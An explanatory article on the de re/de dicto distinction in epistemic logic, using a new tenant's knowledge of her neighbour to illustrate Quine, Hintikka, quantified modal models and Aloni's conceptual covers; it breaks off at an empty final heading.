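# De re and de dicto knowledge about agents: knowing of someone that they are a neighbour without knowing who they are

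## What is the difference between knowing that someone is a neighbour and knowing of someone that they are?

Philosophers and logicians distinguish two kinds of knowledge about people and things. De dicto knowledge (Latin for "about what is said") is knowledge that a statement is true, for example that somebody lives next door. De re knowledge ("about the thing") is knowledge of a particular individual that it has some property, for example of one woman that she lives next door. The same distinction applies to belief, desire and necessity. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1950s about what it takes to have a thought about a particular individual. Logicians, and later computer scientists, have built formal languages for stating the distinction and reasoning with it.

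For example, Ann has just moved into a flat next door to a woman named Bo. What Ann knows about her neighbour depends on what she has come across so far.

In case A, Ann hears only a tap, a radio and footsteps through the wall. She can tell that the flat has an occupant, who might be Bo or a man named Cy, but nothing she has heard makes one more likely than the other.

In case B, Ann sees a woman unlock the door next to hers and go in. The woman is Bo, but Ann doesn't know her name or anything else that would help identify her. Ann still knows of that particular woman that she is a neighbour.

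In case C, Ann has read the name "Bo" on the letterbox next door but has never seen Bo. She knows that a person with that name lives there. If Bo walked past her in the street, Ann would not connect her with the name.

In case B Ann could wave to her neighbour but not address a parcel to her. In case C the reverse is true, and in case A she can do little more than bang on the wall. In every case she knows de dicto that someone is her neighbour. Case B is the puzzling one, because Ann knows of someone that they are a neighbour but does not know who they are.

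One might object that the footsteps in case A are Bo's, so Ann is hearing Bo and already has some contact with her in particular. Philosophers disagree about how much contact de re knowledge requires. For case A, we can assume the minimum, which is that Ann takes the noises as a sign that the flat has an occupant and would have taken anyone else's noises the same way.

### What Ann cannot rule out

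Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a standard way to make such cases exact. It uses possible worlds, which are the different ways things could be. The worlds that Ann cannot rule out, given what she knows, are her epistemic alternatives. She knows that something is so if and only if it is so in all of them.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this approach in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Decades later, he still described knowledge as dividing all scenarios into "those that are compatible with what I know" and those that are not (quoted in Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*).

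The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has an example that is close to Ann's situation. Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see into the yard, which contains a hen that always clucks and no dog. If there were a dog, it would never bark. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether there is a hen and whether there is a dog. Zoe hears the hen, which rules out the two worlds without one. The remaining two differ only in whether there is a dog, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

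This notion of knowledge is demanding because Zoe must rule out every possibility of error. The woman with the key might be a burglar, and the label on the letterbox might be left over from the last tenant. Logicians make the requirement easier to meet by fixing in advance what the worlds may differ over. Here they differ only over who lives next door and what that person's name is, so burglars and old labels are ignored.

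In case A, Ann's alternatives include a world where Bo is next door, another where Cy is, and so on. Somebody is next door in every alternative, which is why Ann knows that someone is a neighbour, but no one person is next door in all of them. In case B, the same woman is next door in every alternative, but she is named Bo in one and Dee in another. In case C, somebody named Bo is next door in every alternative, but in one that is the grey-haired woman from the bakery and in another it is a student Ann has never seen.

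Cases B and C differ because a name is distinct from the individual who bears it. Logicians call a name non-rigid if it may refer to different individuals in different worlds. Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023) make the same distinction in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, using an example of four girls and their hairstyles. One of the girls, Mya, cannot tell two worlds apart. In both worlds the girl named Lia is a logician, but a different girl has that name in each. A girl with a long braid is also a logician in both worlds, but her name differs between them. Mya's knowledge about the girl with the braid is de re, like Ann's in case B. Her knowledge about Lia is de dicto, like Ann's in case C, because it concerns whoever has that name.

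De re knowledge is in general stronger than de dicto knowledge, as Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig (2019) note in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)*, whose examples include knowing who one's neighbours in a social network are. If the same woman is next door in every world Ann considers possible, then someone is next door in each of those worlds, so Ann also knows that someone is. The converse does not hold, as case A shows.

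### Quine's spies

English tends to hide the difference. "Ann knows that someone is her neighbour" can report case A, but a speaker who has just watched Ann nod to the woman on the landing might use the same words to mean that there is a certain person whom Ann knows to be her neighbour. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this ambiguity famous in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). In his examples, a man hunting lions may be after a particular lion, such as an escaped circus animal, or any lion he can find, and someone who wants a sloop may have a certain sloop in mind or may just want to have one. Spanish marks the difference with the form of the verb. *Busco un perro que habla* means that I am looking for a certain dog that talks, while *busco un perro que hable* means that any talking dog will do.

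Quine called the sense that involves a particular object relational and the other notional. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" may mean, in the notional sense, that Ralph believes there are spies or, in the relational sense, that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine wrote that "the difference is vast" and that for most people the notional reading is true and the relational one false. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (2019), points out that only the relational reading would give the FBI a reason to take an interest in Ralph.

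Ralph's case and Ann's have the same structure, except that beliefs can be false and knowledge cannot. Ralph may believe of an innocent man that he is a spy. But if Ann knows of the woman on the landing that she is a neighbour, then the woman is a neighbour, because the actual world is always among the worlds that a knower cannot rule out.

Quine went on to doubt whether the relational sentence even makes sense when written in the obvious logical notation, because Ralph knows one man in two ways without realising they are the same man.

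### Three senses of the distinction

Since Quine, writers have distinguished de re from de dicto in different ways, and quite a few disagreements are about which distinction is meant. Nelson separates a syntactic, a semantic and a metaphysical version of the distinction. His examples concern belief, but they also apply to knowledge.

The syntactic version depends only on the form of a sentence. Verbs such as "knows" and "believes" seem to block replacing one name with another name for the same thing. A sentence is syntactically de re if a pronoun (or, in a formal language, a variable) inside the clause that such a verb governs depends on an expression outside it. "Someone is such that Ann knows that she is a neighbour" is syntactically de re because "she" depends on "someone", which is outside the clause. "Ann knows that someone is a neighbour" and "Ann knows that Bo is a neighbour" are not.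 The question of how quantified epistemic logic expresses the difference concerns this version. So, largely, does the question of how new information turns one kind of knowledge into the other, because it is about getting from a sentence with "someone" after "knows" to one with "someone" before it.

On the semantic version, a sentence is de re if its truth is guaranteed to survive replacing a designation with another designation of the same individual. Suppose that Bo is the town's only dentist, but Ann has no way of knowing this. In case B, "Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour" is true, and so is "Ann knows of the town's only dentist that she is a neighbour". Bo's name and her job are the reporter's words, and Ann need not have them. By contrast, "Ann knows that the woman she saw on the landing is a neighbour" becomes false if "the town's only dentist" replaces "the woman she saw on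 the landing".

People disagree about sentences with a proper name after "knows that". Most would say that in case B Ann does not know that Bo is a neighbour, because she has never heard of anyone called Bo. The logics with non-rigid names give the same result, since in some of Ann's alternatives the woman next door has another name. Followers of what Nelson calls Naive Russellianism hold instead that a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence, even inside "knows that". If they are right, "Ann knows that Bo is a neighbour" is already true in case B, and the sentence is syntactically de dicto but semantically de re. Followers of Gottlob Frege, who hold that the way a person thinks of an object belongs to the content of the thought, say that anything syntactically de dicto is also semantically de dicto. Whether substitution holds also matters when someone knows the same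 person in two ways without realising it, when agents are unsure who the other agents are, and when logicians ask whether knowledge about names can define knowledge about individuals.

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, give the reporter even more freedom. In their example, a woman leaves a museum and sees a parked car without realising that it is an unmarked police vehicle. They count her as de re aware of a police vehicle because the car is there in all her alternatives and does in fact belong to the police. She knows from a text message that her taxi has arrived, but it is waiting round the corner where she cannot see it, so she is aware of it only de dicto. De re awareness in this sense is weaker than de re knowledge. On their definition, if Ann saw Bo at the supermarket and had no idea that Bo lived next door, Ann would be de re aware of a neighbour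 but would not know of Bo that she is one.

An attribution is metaphysically de re with respect to Bo if it directly ascribes a property to Bo herself. "Bo is someone whom Ann knows to be a neighbour" seems to be one. By contrast, "'Bo' has two letters" is about a name on a letterbox, and involves Bo only because the name is hers. Nelson argues that any attribution that is de re in this sense must also be semantically de re. If replacing one designation of Bo with another could make the attribution false, its truth would depend partly on how one refers to Bo, not only on how she is.

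In his example of the metaphysical sense, Sally has general reasons to think that exactly one person is at Disneyland today and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill. Brenda has watched Bill from her hotel window and seen that he is happy. Both women believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but intuitively only Brenda believes it of Bill. In case A, Ann is like Sally. She knows that the person next door is a neighbour, because anybody next door would be, and that person happens to be Bo. In case B, she is like Brenda. Some philosophers reject the intuition and count Sally's belief as being about Bill too.

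The metaphysical version raises the questions of what must connect a knower to a person and whether Ann can know something of Bo without knowing who Bo is. It also bears on when it matters in practice which kind of knowledge someone has. None of the three versions captures knowledge about oneself. A woman who sees herself in a mirror without recognising herself can know of that woman that she is somebody's neighbour without being able to say "I am somebody's neighbour".

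### The same words in logics of strategy

Some logicians have used "de re" and "de dicto" for a different distinction, the order of quantifiers in statements about what players can achieve. In *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning*, Goranko and Ju (2021) give the example of two students, Alice and Bob. Alice is coming to campus to meet her supervisor in his office, the library or the café, and Bob wants to run into her. "Whichever way Alice acts, Bob can act so as to meet her" has two readings. Bob may have a suitable answer to each of her choices, so that he will succeed if he learns where she is going. Or he may have one action that works against all of them, such as waiting at the only entrance if all three places are in the same building. In *A Logic for Conditional Strategic Reasoning*, a set of slides on the same work, Goranko (2022) says that a conference version called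 these abilities de dicto and de re. He and Ju have since renamed them reactive and proactive.

It is easy to see why the terms are used in both cases. "Ann knows" means "in every one of Ann's alternatives", so "there is someone whom Ann knows to be a neighbour" puts "there is" before "every", as in the case of Bob waiting at the entrance. But what varies on campus is Alice's choice, while what varies for Ann is how the world might be for all she knows. Goranko and Ju also leave knowledge out of their formal language. Naumov and Ovchinnikova warn against confusing the two uses, and add that their own contrast, between knowledge about a name and knowledge about its bearer, does not appear to reduce to quantifier order.

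Ann's case has a parallel in knowledge about strategies. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies (2014)* gives the example of a game in which a player knows that she has a winning move but cannot tell which move it is. Her knowledge is de dicto in the ordinary sense, like Ann's, but about a move instead of a neighbour.

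## How does quantified epistemic logic express the difference?

Quantified epistemic logic is predicate logic, the logic of "some" and "every", plus a symbol for knowing. K_a means "Ann knows that", N(a,x) means "x is a neighbour of Ann", and ∃x means "there is someone, x, such that". So K_a ∃x N(a,x) means Ann knows there is someone who is her neighbour, and ∃x K_a N(a,x) means there is someone whom Ann knows to be her neighbour. The formulas differ only in the order of K_a and ∃x. Both formulas come from Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig.

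In ∃x K_a N(a,x), a quantifier outside "knows" binds a variable inside it. Philosophers call this quantifying in. Quine had doubts about it, but possible-worlds models at least define when such a formula is true.

### The language and its models

The language has two kinds of term for people. Names, such as Bo, are non-rigid. Variables, such as x, are rigid, so once x stands for a person, it stands for that person in every world. The language also has predicates for properties and relations, an identity sign, "not", "and" and "if", the quantifiers ∃x ("someone") and ∀x ("everyone"), and K_a.

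A model has a set of worlds and a set of people, called the domain. In the simplest models, every world has the same domain. For each person, the model links the worlds that person cannot tell apart. Every world is linked to itself, links run both ways, and if one world is linked to a second and the second to a third, the first is linked to the third. An interpretation fixes who has which name and which properties in each world. Wang and Seligman's *When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (2018) allows a person to have several names in a world, or none.

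The following rules determine whether a formula is true at a world. The letter φ stands for any formula.

- N(a,x) is true at a world if the person x stands for is a neighbour of Ann there. If a name such as Bo takes the place of x, what counts is who has that name in that world.
- x = Bo is true at a world if the person x stands for has the name Bo there.
- ∃x φ is true at a world if φ is true there for at least one choice of a person as the value of x. ∀x φ requires φ to be true for every choice.
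- K_a φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world that Ann cannot tell apart from w. Variables keep their values from one world to the next.

"Not", "and" and "if" work as usual within each world. The letter a stands for Ann in every world, so there is no doubt about who the knower is, though other logics allow that doubt too.

The formula ∃x K_a N(a,x) is true when the same person is Ann's neighbour in all of her alternatives, whereas K_a ∃x N(a,x) requires only that she have a neighbour in each alternative, who may be a different person each time.

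### Ann's three cases in one model

Suppose there are two people apart from Ann, d1 and d2. Exactly one of them is her neighbour, and exactly one is named Bo. The labels d1 and d2 belong to the model, and Ann does not know them. There are four possible worlds, and w1 is the actual one.

| World | Ann's neighbour | Person with the name Bo |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | d1 | d1 |
| w2 | d2 | d1 |
| w3 | d1 | d2 |
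| w4 | d2 | d2 |

In case A, Ann cannot rule out any of the four worlds. In case B, she sees d1 go in next door, which rules out w2 and w4. In case C, the name on the letterbox rules out w2 and w3, where the neighbour has a different name.

| | K_a ∃x N(a,x) | ∃x K_a N(a,x) | K_a N(a,Bo) | ∃x K_a (x = Bo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: w1, w2, w3, w4 | true | false | false | false |
| Case B: w1, w3 | true | true | false | false |
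| Case C: w1, w4 | true | false | true | false |

The first column is true throughout because every world contains a neighbour. In case B, d1 is next door in both w1 and w3, so there is someone whom Ann knows to be her neighbour. But Ann does not know that Bo is her neighbour, because in w3 the name belongs to d2, who lives elsewhere. In case C, the person named Bo is next door in both w1 and w4, so Ann does know that Bo is her neighbour. That person is d1 in one world and d2 in the other, so there is nobody whom she knows to be her neighbour. The last column is false throughout because in each case the name belongs to d1 in one of Ann's alternatives and to d2 in another.

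The last column is true if Ann's alternatives are w1 and w2. She might know Bo from work, for example, without knowing where Bo lives. The de re column and the last two columns describe three pieces of knowledge, and Ann can have any one of them alone. She cannot have exactly two, because any two together rule out every world except w1, and then she has the third as well.

### Why de re knowledge implies de dicto knowledge

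If ∃x K_a N(a,x) is true at a world w, some person d is Ann's neighbour in every world she cannot tell apart from w. So ∃x N(a,x) is true in each of those worlds, and K_a ∃x N(a,x) is true at w.

The proof assumes that x stands for d in every world and that d is in every world's domain. It assumes nothing about Ann's links between worlds, so it also works for belief. Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, calls the belief version the Principle of Importation.

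Cases A and C are both countermodels to the converse, and case C needs only two worlds. The converse can fail even without uncertainty about names. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig, 2020) gives a planning example in which a box is red in one world and green in the other, and every name has the same reference in both. The agents know that the box has some colour, but there is no colour that they know it to have.

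The countermodels need at least two candidates. If d1 were the only person in the domain besides Ann, and nobody could be their own neighbour, then knowing that someone is next door would amount to knowing of d1 that she is next door.

With a short list of candidates, one can express the difference without quantifiers. "Ann knows that d1 or d2 is her neighbour" is de dicto, and "Ann knows that d1 is her neighbour or Ann knows that d2 is" is de re. Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig point out that such formulas depend on the circumstances. Each additional person in the building would require another clause, while ∃x K_a N(a,x) would stay the same.

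### What happens to names inside "knows"

If Bo is a dentist, then someone is a dentist. Logicians call this inference existential generalisation, and it is not valid for a name within the scope of "knows". In case C, K_a N(a,Bo) is true but ∃x K_a N(a,x) is false. The inference would be valid if Bo were a variable, because a variable refers to the same person in every alternative.

The inference also becomes valid if we add the premise ∃x K_a (x = Bo). Suppose one person d is named Bo in all of Ann's alternatives, and the person named Bo is her neighbour in all of them. Then d is her neighbour in all of them, which is what ∃x K_a N(a,x) requires. Hintikka read the added premise as "Ann knows who Bo is". Philosophers dispute that reading, but the inference is valid either way.

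Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic* shows that when a formula contains a further "knows" or "believes", the inference also requires the agent to be consistent and aware of which attitudes she has and which she lacks. Knowledge in the models described here always meets those conditions.

A related step goes from "Ann knows that Bo is her neighbour" to "Ann knows of Bo that she is her neighbour", and philosophers call it exportation. (Aloni uses the same word for the invalid step from K_a ∃x to ∃x K_a.) The conclusion takes the name outside K_a:

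∃x (x = Bo ∧ K_a N(a,x))

Here the actual world determines who Bo is, and Ann's alternatives determine only what she knows about that person. The formula is true in case B and false in case C, so exportation fails in case C. Case B shows that the reverse step fails too.

Knowing who Bo is also makes exportation valid. For belief, exportation needs a stronger premise, as one of Aloni's examples shows. Ralph believes that Yeltsin is president of Russia, when in fact Putin is, and that the president is bald. There is someone whom Ralph takes to be the president, so there is someone whom he believes to be bald, namely Yeltsin. It does not follow that he believes this of Putin, the actual president. For that, Ralph must also be right about who the president is. Knowing who the president is guarantees this, since the actual world is always among the alternatives for knowledge.

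In Wang and Seligman's example, Charles sees Bob kill Adam but does not know either man's name. Dave hears on the news that Bob killed Adam but would not recognize either man. Charles's knowledge is like Ann's in case B, and Dave's is like hers in case C.

Replacing one name with another can also make a true sentence false. Suppose again that Bo is the town's only dentist, and treat "the dentist" as a name. In case C, Ann knows that Bo is her neighbour. But she has heard nothing about dentists, so her alternatives include a world like w1 except that the dentist is d2, who lives elsewhere. She therefore does not know that the dentist is her neighbour. Outside the scope of "knows", the replacement preserves truth. For example, if Bo is the dentist and Bo is tall, then the dentist is tall.

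If two variables x and y stand for the same person, however, they do so in every world, so Ann automatically knows that x = y. The logic therefore cannot describe Ann meeting one woman twice and wondering whether it was the same woman, the kind of case that worried Quine.

Finding axioms that fit these truth conditions has been harder than stating the conditions. If an axiom allowed any two names for the same person to replace each other everywhere, we could prove that Ann knows the dentist to be her neighbour. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues therefore allowed only variables to replace each other. In *Semantic Incompleteness of Liberman et al. (2020)'s Hilbert-style System*, Sawasaki (2025) proved that this restriction makes the axioms too weak. They cannot be used to prove that if x is Bo and x is tall, then Bo is tall, although this is true in every model and does not involve knowledge.

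Sawasaki's proof uses artificial models in which what a name refers to depends on the predicate used with it. "Lewis" can stand for C. I. Lewis in a sentence about who wrote *Symbolic Logic* and for David Lewis in one about who wrote *Counterfactuals*. All of the 2020 axioms are true in these models but the formula about Bo is not, so the axioms cannot prove it. This does not affect the truth conditions or the results about Ann. Wang and Seligman avoid the problem by using a smaller language without quantifiers, for which they have a complete set of axioms. Those axioms let names for the same person replace each other in simple statements that do not contain "knows".

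### Knowing something of a person who is in fact a neighbour

Suppose that Ann, still in case A, has seen Bo at the supermarket with her arm in plaster. She has no idea that this woman lives next door. Write P(x) for "x has an arm in plaster". Then the following formula is true:

∃x (N(a,x) ∧ K_a P(x))

Someone is Ann's neighbour, and Ann knows of that person that they have an arm in plaster. "Neighbour" is outside K_a, so it is the reporter's description and not part of what Ann knows. Her knowledge about the plaster is de re, but she has no de re knowledge that anyone is a neighbour.

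In the model, let d1 have an arm in plaster in all four worlds and d2 in none. The formula is true at w1 because d1 lives next door there and has an arm in plaster in all of Ann's alternatives. The de dicto formula K_a ∃x (N(a,x) ∧ P(x)) is false because the neighbour in w2 is d2, who has no arm in plaster. So Ann does not know that she has a neighbour with an arm in plaster. The de re formula ∃x K_a (N(a,x) ∧ P(x)) is also false, because it implies the de dicto formula.

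The implication does not hold in the other direction either. If Ann hears a trumpet through the wall, she knows that she has a neighbour who plays the trumpet, but she may not know of any particular person that they play it.

Ann also cannot tell that the formula with "neighbour" outside the scope of K_a is true. It is false at w2, because d2 is the neighbour there and has no plaster, and Ann cannot tell w1 from w2. In case B, by contrast, ∃x K_a N(a,x) is true in both of Ann's alternatives, so she knows that it is true.

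Naumov and Pavlova call this third pattern de re too. In one of their examples, a self-driving car brakes for a person on the road who is attending a conference. The car's autopilot knows of that person that they are crossing, but only the reporter describes them as attending a conference. Another of their examples has two rules for a security guard and a robot of the i17 series. The robot must introduce itself if the guard knows that it is there. The guard must report to a supervisor if she knows that a robot of that series is there. "Is an i17" stands inside the guard's knowledge in her rule but outside it in the robot's rule, because there would be no point in an introduction if she already knew what the robot was.

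Replacing P with N in the third pattern gives "there is a neighbour whom Ann knows to be a neighbour". This is equivalent to ∃x K_a N(a,x), because whatever Ann knows is true. But beliefs can be false, so "there is a spy whom Ralph believes to be a spy" is a stronger claim than "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy", which is true even if the only person Ralph suspects is innocent.

Some logicians mark the de re/de dicto distinction in the knowledge operator itself. *A New Approach to Epistemic Logic* attaches a name to the operator if the reporter supplies it. "All Mary's friends know that she likes Paul" then has one formula in which the friends know this of Mary, and another in which "Mary" is part of what they know. In *Free Quantified Epistemic Logics*, Corsi and Orlandelli (2013) draw a similar distinction between "knowledge of" and "knowledge that".

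### When it is uncertain who exists

In each model so far, every world contains the same people. As a result, Ann knows exactly how many people there are, and she knows of every person that they exist, which is unrealistic for someone who has just moved in.

Two formulas make the assumption explicit:

- the Barcan formula, after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus: ∀x K_a P(x) → K_a ∀x P(x)
- its converse: K_a ∀x P(x) → ∀x K_a P(x)

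Both are valid if the domain is fixed, but they can fail if it varies. For example, let the domain of each world be the tenants of Ann's building in that world. Suppose that Ann has met all the other tenants and knows of each tenant, herself included, that they are friendly. The Barcan formula would then imply that she knows that all tenants are friendly. But she may not know that she has met them all. If one of her alternatives contains a further, grumpy tenant who does not exist in the actual world, she does not know that all tenants are friendly.

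For the converse, suppose Ann knows from her lease that every tenant pays for the lift. A tenant lives in the attic, but she has no idea he exists. In some of her alternatives he does not exist and therefore pays for nothing, so she does not know of him that he pays.

Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues describe the Barcan formula as ruling out domains that grow, so that no alternative has additional people, and its converse as ruling out domains that shrink, so that no alternative has people missing. According to Aloni, the standard way to give up only the Barcan formula is to let domains grow, so that everyone in a world also exists in the worlds accessible from it. That works for belief but not for knowledge, because Ann's links run both ways. If w2 had more people than w1, the domain would shrink in going from w2 to w1. A logic of knowledge therefore has to give up both formulas or neither.

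If we give up both, we have to decide what is true of people in worlds where they do not exist. Nobody can be a neighbour in a world without existing there. So if Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour, Bo exists in all of Ann's alternatives, and the proof that de re knowledge implies de dicto knowledge still works.

Negative properties are more awkward. Suppose the attic tenant does not smoke in any of Ann's alternatives where he exists, and we also count "he does not smoke" as true in the alternatives where he does not exist. Then there is someone whom Ann "knows" not to smoke, although she does not know that he exists. If everyone smokes in one of the alternatives without him, she does not know that there is a non-smoker, so de re knowledge no longer implies de dicto knowledge. The obvious remedy is to require that the person exist in all of Ann's alternatives.

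Naumov and Pavlova build that requirement into de re awareness. Their models specify which agents are present in each world. The relation that represents which worlds an agent cannot tell apart covers only worlds where that agent is present. Ann may therefore be unsure whether the attic tenant exists, but not whether she herself exists.

Names need similar care, because a name may refer to an agent who does not exist in a given world. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (2025) handles this by allowing names only in an operator that assigns the name's bearer to a variable and keeps track of whether that agent exists. Wang and Seligman use a similar operator mainly to separate de re from de dicto readings.

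Uncertainty about who exists makes little difference to Ann's cases. In case A, some of her alternatives may now contain a neighbour who does not exist in the actual world, but she still knows that someone is next door. In case B, she has seen Bo, so Bo exists and is next door in all of her alternatives.

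## Can you know something of a person without knowing who the person is?

After watching a woman unlock the door next to hers, Ann might tell a friend, "I've seen my neighbour, but I don't know who she is." People often say such things, but on Hintikka's (1962) account Ann's remark cannot be true, because knowing something of a particular person requires knowing who that person is.

The model of Ann's cases may seem to have settled this already. In case B there is someone whom she knows to be her neighbour, and yet she does not know who Bo is. But that depends on the name "Bo", which Ann has never come across, and her remark is about the woman she saw. Let n stand for "Ann's neighbour", a non-rigid description that refers in each world to whoever lives next door there. By Hintikka's definition, Ann knows who her neighbour is if

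∃x K_a (x = n)

Each world in the model has exactly one neighbour, so a person lives next door in all of Ann's alternatives exactly when that person is n in all of them. The formula is therefore true exactly when ∃x K_a N(a,x) is true, and both are true in case B. So by Hintikka's definition, Ann does know who her neighbour is and was wrong to tell her friend otherwise.

### Hintikka's argument

Hintikka considers what it takes for there to be someone whom Ann knows to have some property. In case A, she might hear a trumpet through the wall. If there were someone whom she knew to play it, that person could not be Bo, because for all she knows Bo lives elsewhere and has never touched a trumpet. The same goes for Cy. Fontaine (2018) explains in *L'échec de la généralisation existentielle chez Hintikka* that the laws of quantification and identity should guarantee that we have properly identified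 the individuals we talk about, but that these laws fail inside "knows".

Hintikka's remedy was to add the premise that Ann knows who her neighbour is, which he expressed with the formula above. This reading of the formula is natural, since someone who does not know who the neighbour is still has several candidates, and finding out means narrowing them to one.

Even if the de re formula needs a single individual, having one may not amount to knowing who somebody is. Hintikka himself admitted, in a footnote that Aloni quotes, that it is often hard to tell whether a sentence of the form "a knows who b is" is true, and that the criteria for it are "highly variable". His formula does not allow for that variation.

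### Identifying people by sight and in public

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance-Individuation by Acquaintance* (1991, first published in 1972), Hintikka returned to the subject through Bertrand Russell's doctrine of knowledge by acquaintance. By then he held that there is more than one way to decide whether a person in one possible world is the same as a person in another.

Mutanen's *Identity and the Methods of Identification* illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto. You are looking at identical twins and cannot tell which is which. What you see leaves two possible worlds open, one with the first twin on the left and one with the second twin on the left. If you identify people by their place in your visual field, the person on the left in one world is also the person on the left in the other, but if you go by which twin it is, that person is on the right in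 the other world.

Hintikka distinguished two methods of identifying individuals across possible worlds. The perceptual method uses the observer's visual field, while the physical or public method uses facts independent of the observer, such as the continuity of bodies and memories. Either method connects individuals in different worlds along what he called world lines, which are functions that each pick out one individual in each world.

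Following Hintikka, Mutanen gives each method of identification its own quantifier. Ann sees Bo if there is someone, identified perceptually, who is in fact Bo and whom Ann sees to be there. Ann sees who Bo is if there is someone, identified publicly, who is Bo in every world compatible with what Ann sees. In case B, Ann sees Bo but does not see who Bo is. Her remark to her friend is therefore consistent, because she has identified her neighbour perceptually but not publicly.

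Lewis (1983), in *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, agreed that the perceptual method was important but found a gap in it. The method matches people across worlds by their relations to Ann, so it works only if we have already matched Ann herself across worlds, and neither acquaintance nor description can do that. The gap doesn't show in the model of Ann's cases because we stipulated that the letter a stands for Ann in every world. It matters most for knowledge about oneself. Lewis proposed that the alternatives should be possible individuals situated in worlds instead of whole worlds.

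### Knowing who for a purpose

The public and perceptual methods of identifying people may not be enough. Boër and Lycan argued in *Knowing who* that whether someone knows who a person is depends on the purpose at hand. One of their examples is Alphonse, the rightful heir to the Albanian throne, who has never been told that he is. We might say to him, "You don't know who you are." He knows his own name and would recognise himself in a photograph, so neither the public method (if it goes by names) nor the perceptual one explains why this seems true. He is missing a fact about the succession. Hintikka's formula makes the remark even harder to explain if "you" refers to Alphonse in every world, because the remark would then be true only if Alphonse didn't know that he was himself.

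In case B, Ann knows who her neighbour is for the purpose of picking them out of a police line-up, but she couldn't give a courier their name for a delivery form.

Aloni gives an example in which the purpose of a question changes while your knowledge stays the same. The ace of hearts and the ace of spades lie face down, side by side, and you can't tell them apart from the back. You must pick one. Hearts wins you ten dollars, and spades costs you ten. Do you know which card is the winning card? The answer is yes if someone wants to check that you understand the rules, because you can tell them that it is the ace of hearts, but no if someone wants to win the money, because you can't tell them whether to turn over the left card or the right one.

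### Conceptual covers

Aloni explains that the answer differs depending on whether we identify the cards by suit or by position. Her formal account uses individual concepts, which, like world lines, pick out one individual in each world. The concept expressed by "the card on the left" picks out the ace of hearts in some worlds and the ace of spades in others.

A conceptual cover is a set of individual concepts that, in each world, picks out every individual exactly once. "The card on the left" and "the card on the right" form a cover, and so do "the ace of hearts" and "the ace of spades". "The card on the left" and "the ace of spades" do not form a cover, because in a world where the left-hand card is the ace of spades, both pick out that card and neither picks out the other.

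Each variable now has an index, such as the n in x_n, that stands for a cover, and the context determines which cover it is. The rule for "someone" becomes:

- ∃x_n φ is true at a world if φ is true there for at least one concept in cover n as the value of x_n.

In each world, x_n stands for the individual that the concept picks out there. So variables still stand for people or cards, not concepts, but the same variable may stand for different individuals in different worlds. The rule for K_a stays the same.

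"You know which card is the winning card" becomes ∃x_n K (x_n = c), where c is the winning card. In the two worlds compatible with what you know, the ace of hearts is the winning card, but it is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If n is the cover by suit, the formula is true, because "the ace of hearts" picks out the winning card in both worlds. If n is the cover by position, the formula is false, because "the card on the left" and "the card on the right" each pick out the winning card in only one world. The formula is trivially true if n is the cover consisting of "the winning card" and "the losing card".

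If variables ranged over all individual concepts, "Ann's neighbour" would always be among them, so in case A there would be someone whom Ann knew to be her neighbour. As Aloni points out, the step from K_a ∃x to ∃x K_a would become valid, and the formulas would no longer separate de dicto from de re. Covers avoid this because the context can supply a set of concepts that leaves out "Ann's neighbour".

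### Ann's cases under a cover by sight and a cover by name

In each world of Ann's model, one of the two candidates has the name Bo, and we can now add that the other has the name Dee. The cover by sight consists of "the person with d1's face" and "the person with d2's face". Faces stay the same from world to world, so each concept has the same value everywhere. The cover by name consists of "Bo" and "Dee". "Bo" picks out d1 in w1 and w2 but d2 in w3 and w4, and "Dee" picks out whoever is left. (Both covers also need a concept for Ann, which makes no difference because she is not her own neighbour.)

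In case B, Ann's alternatives are w1 and w3, and d1 is next door in both. If people are identified by sight, "the person with d1's face" picks out the neighbour in both worlds, so ∃x_n K_a N(a,x_n) is true. If they are identified by name, the formula is false, because "Bo" picks out the neighbour only in w1 and "Dee" only in w3.

In case C the alternatives are w1 and w4. The neighbour is d1 in w1 and d2 in w4, so neither face belongs to the neighbour in both worlds, and the formula is false when people are identified by sight. It is true when they are identified by name, because the person named Bo is next door in both worlds.

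The table gives the results for ∃x_n K_a N(a,x_n). The last column is for a cover by address, which consists of "the person next door" and "the person who lives elsewhere".

| | By sight | By name | By address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | false | false | true |
| Case B | true | false | true |
| Case C | false | true | true |

The de dicto formula is true in all three cases under every cover. Aloni proved that the choice of cover matters only where a variable inside "knows" depends on a quantifier outside it.

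Now write s for the cover by sight and m for the cover by name. In case B the following is true:

∃x_s K_a N(a,x_s) ∧ ¬∃y_m K_a (y_m = n)

There is someone, identified by sight, whom Ann knows to be her neighbour, but no one, identified by name, whom she knows to be her neighbour. This fairly captures what she told her friend. In case C, she could instead say that she knows who lives next door, someone called Bo, but would not recognise her.

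Aloni has evidence from sentences unrelated to the neighbour puzzle that covers can change in the middle of a sentence. "John knows every European capital" means that for each country John can name the capital. "Every capital" therefore identifies the capitals by country (the capital of Germany, the capital of Italy and so on), while John's knowledge identifies them by name. If both parts used the same cover, the sentence would be trivially true, because anyone knows that the capital of Italy is the capital of Italy. Changes of cover also allow Aloni to describe someone like Quine's Ralph, who knows one man in two ways without realising it.

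### What stays the same with a single cover

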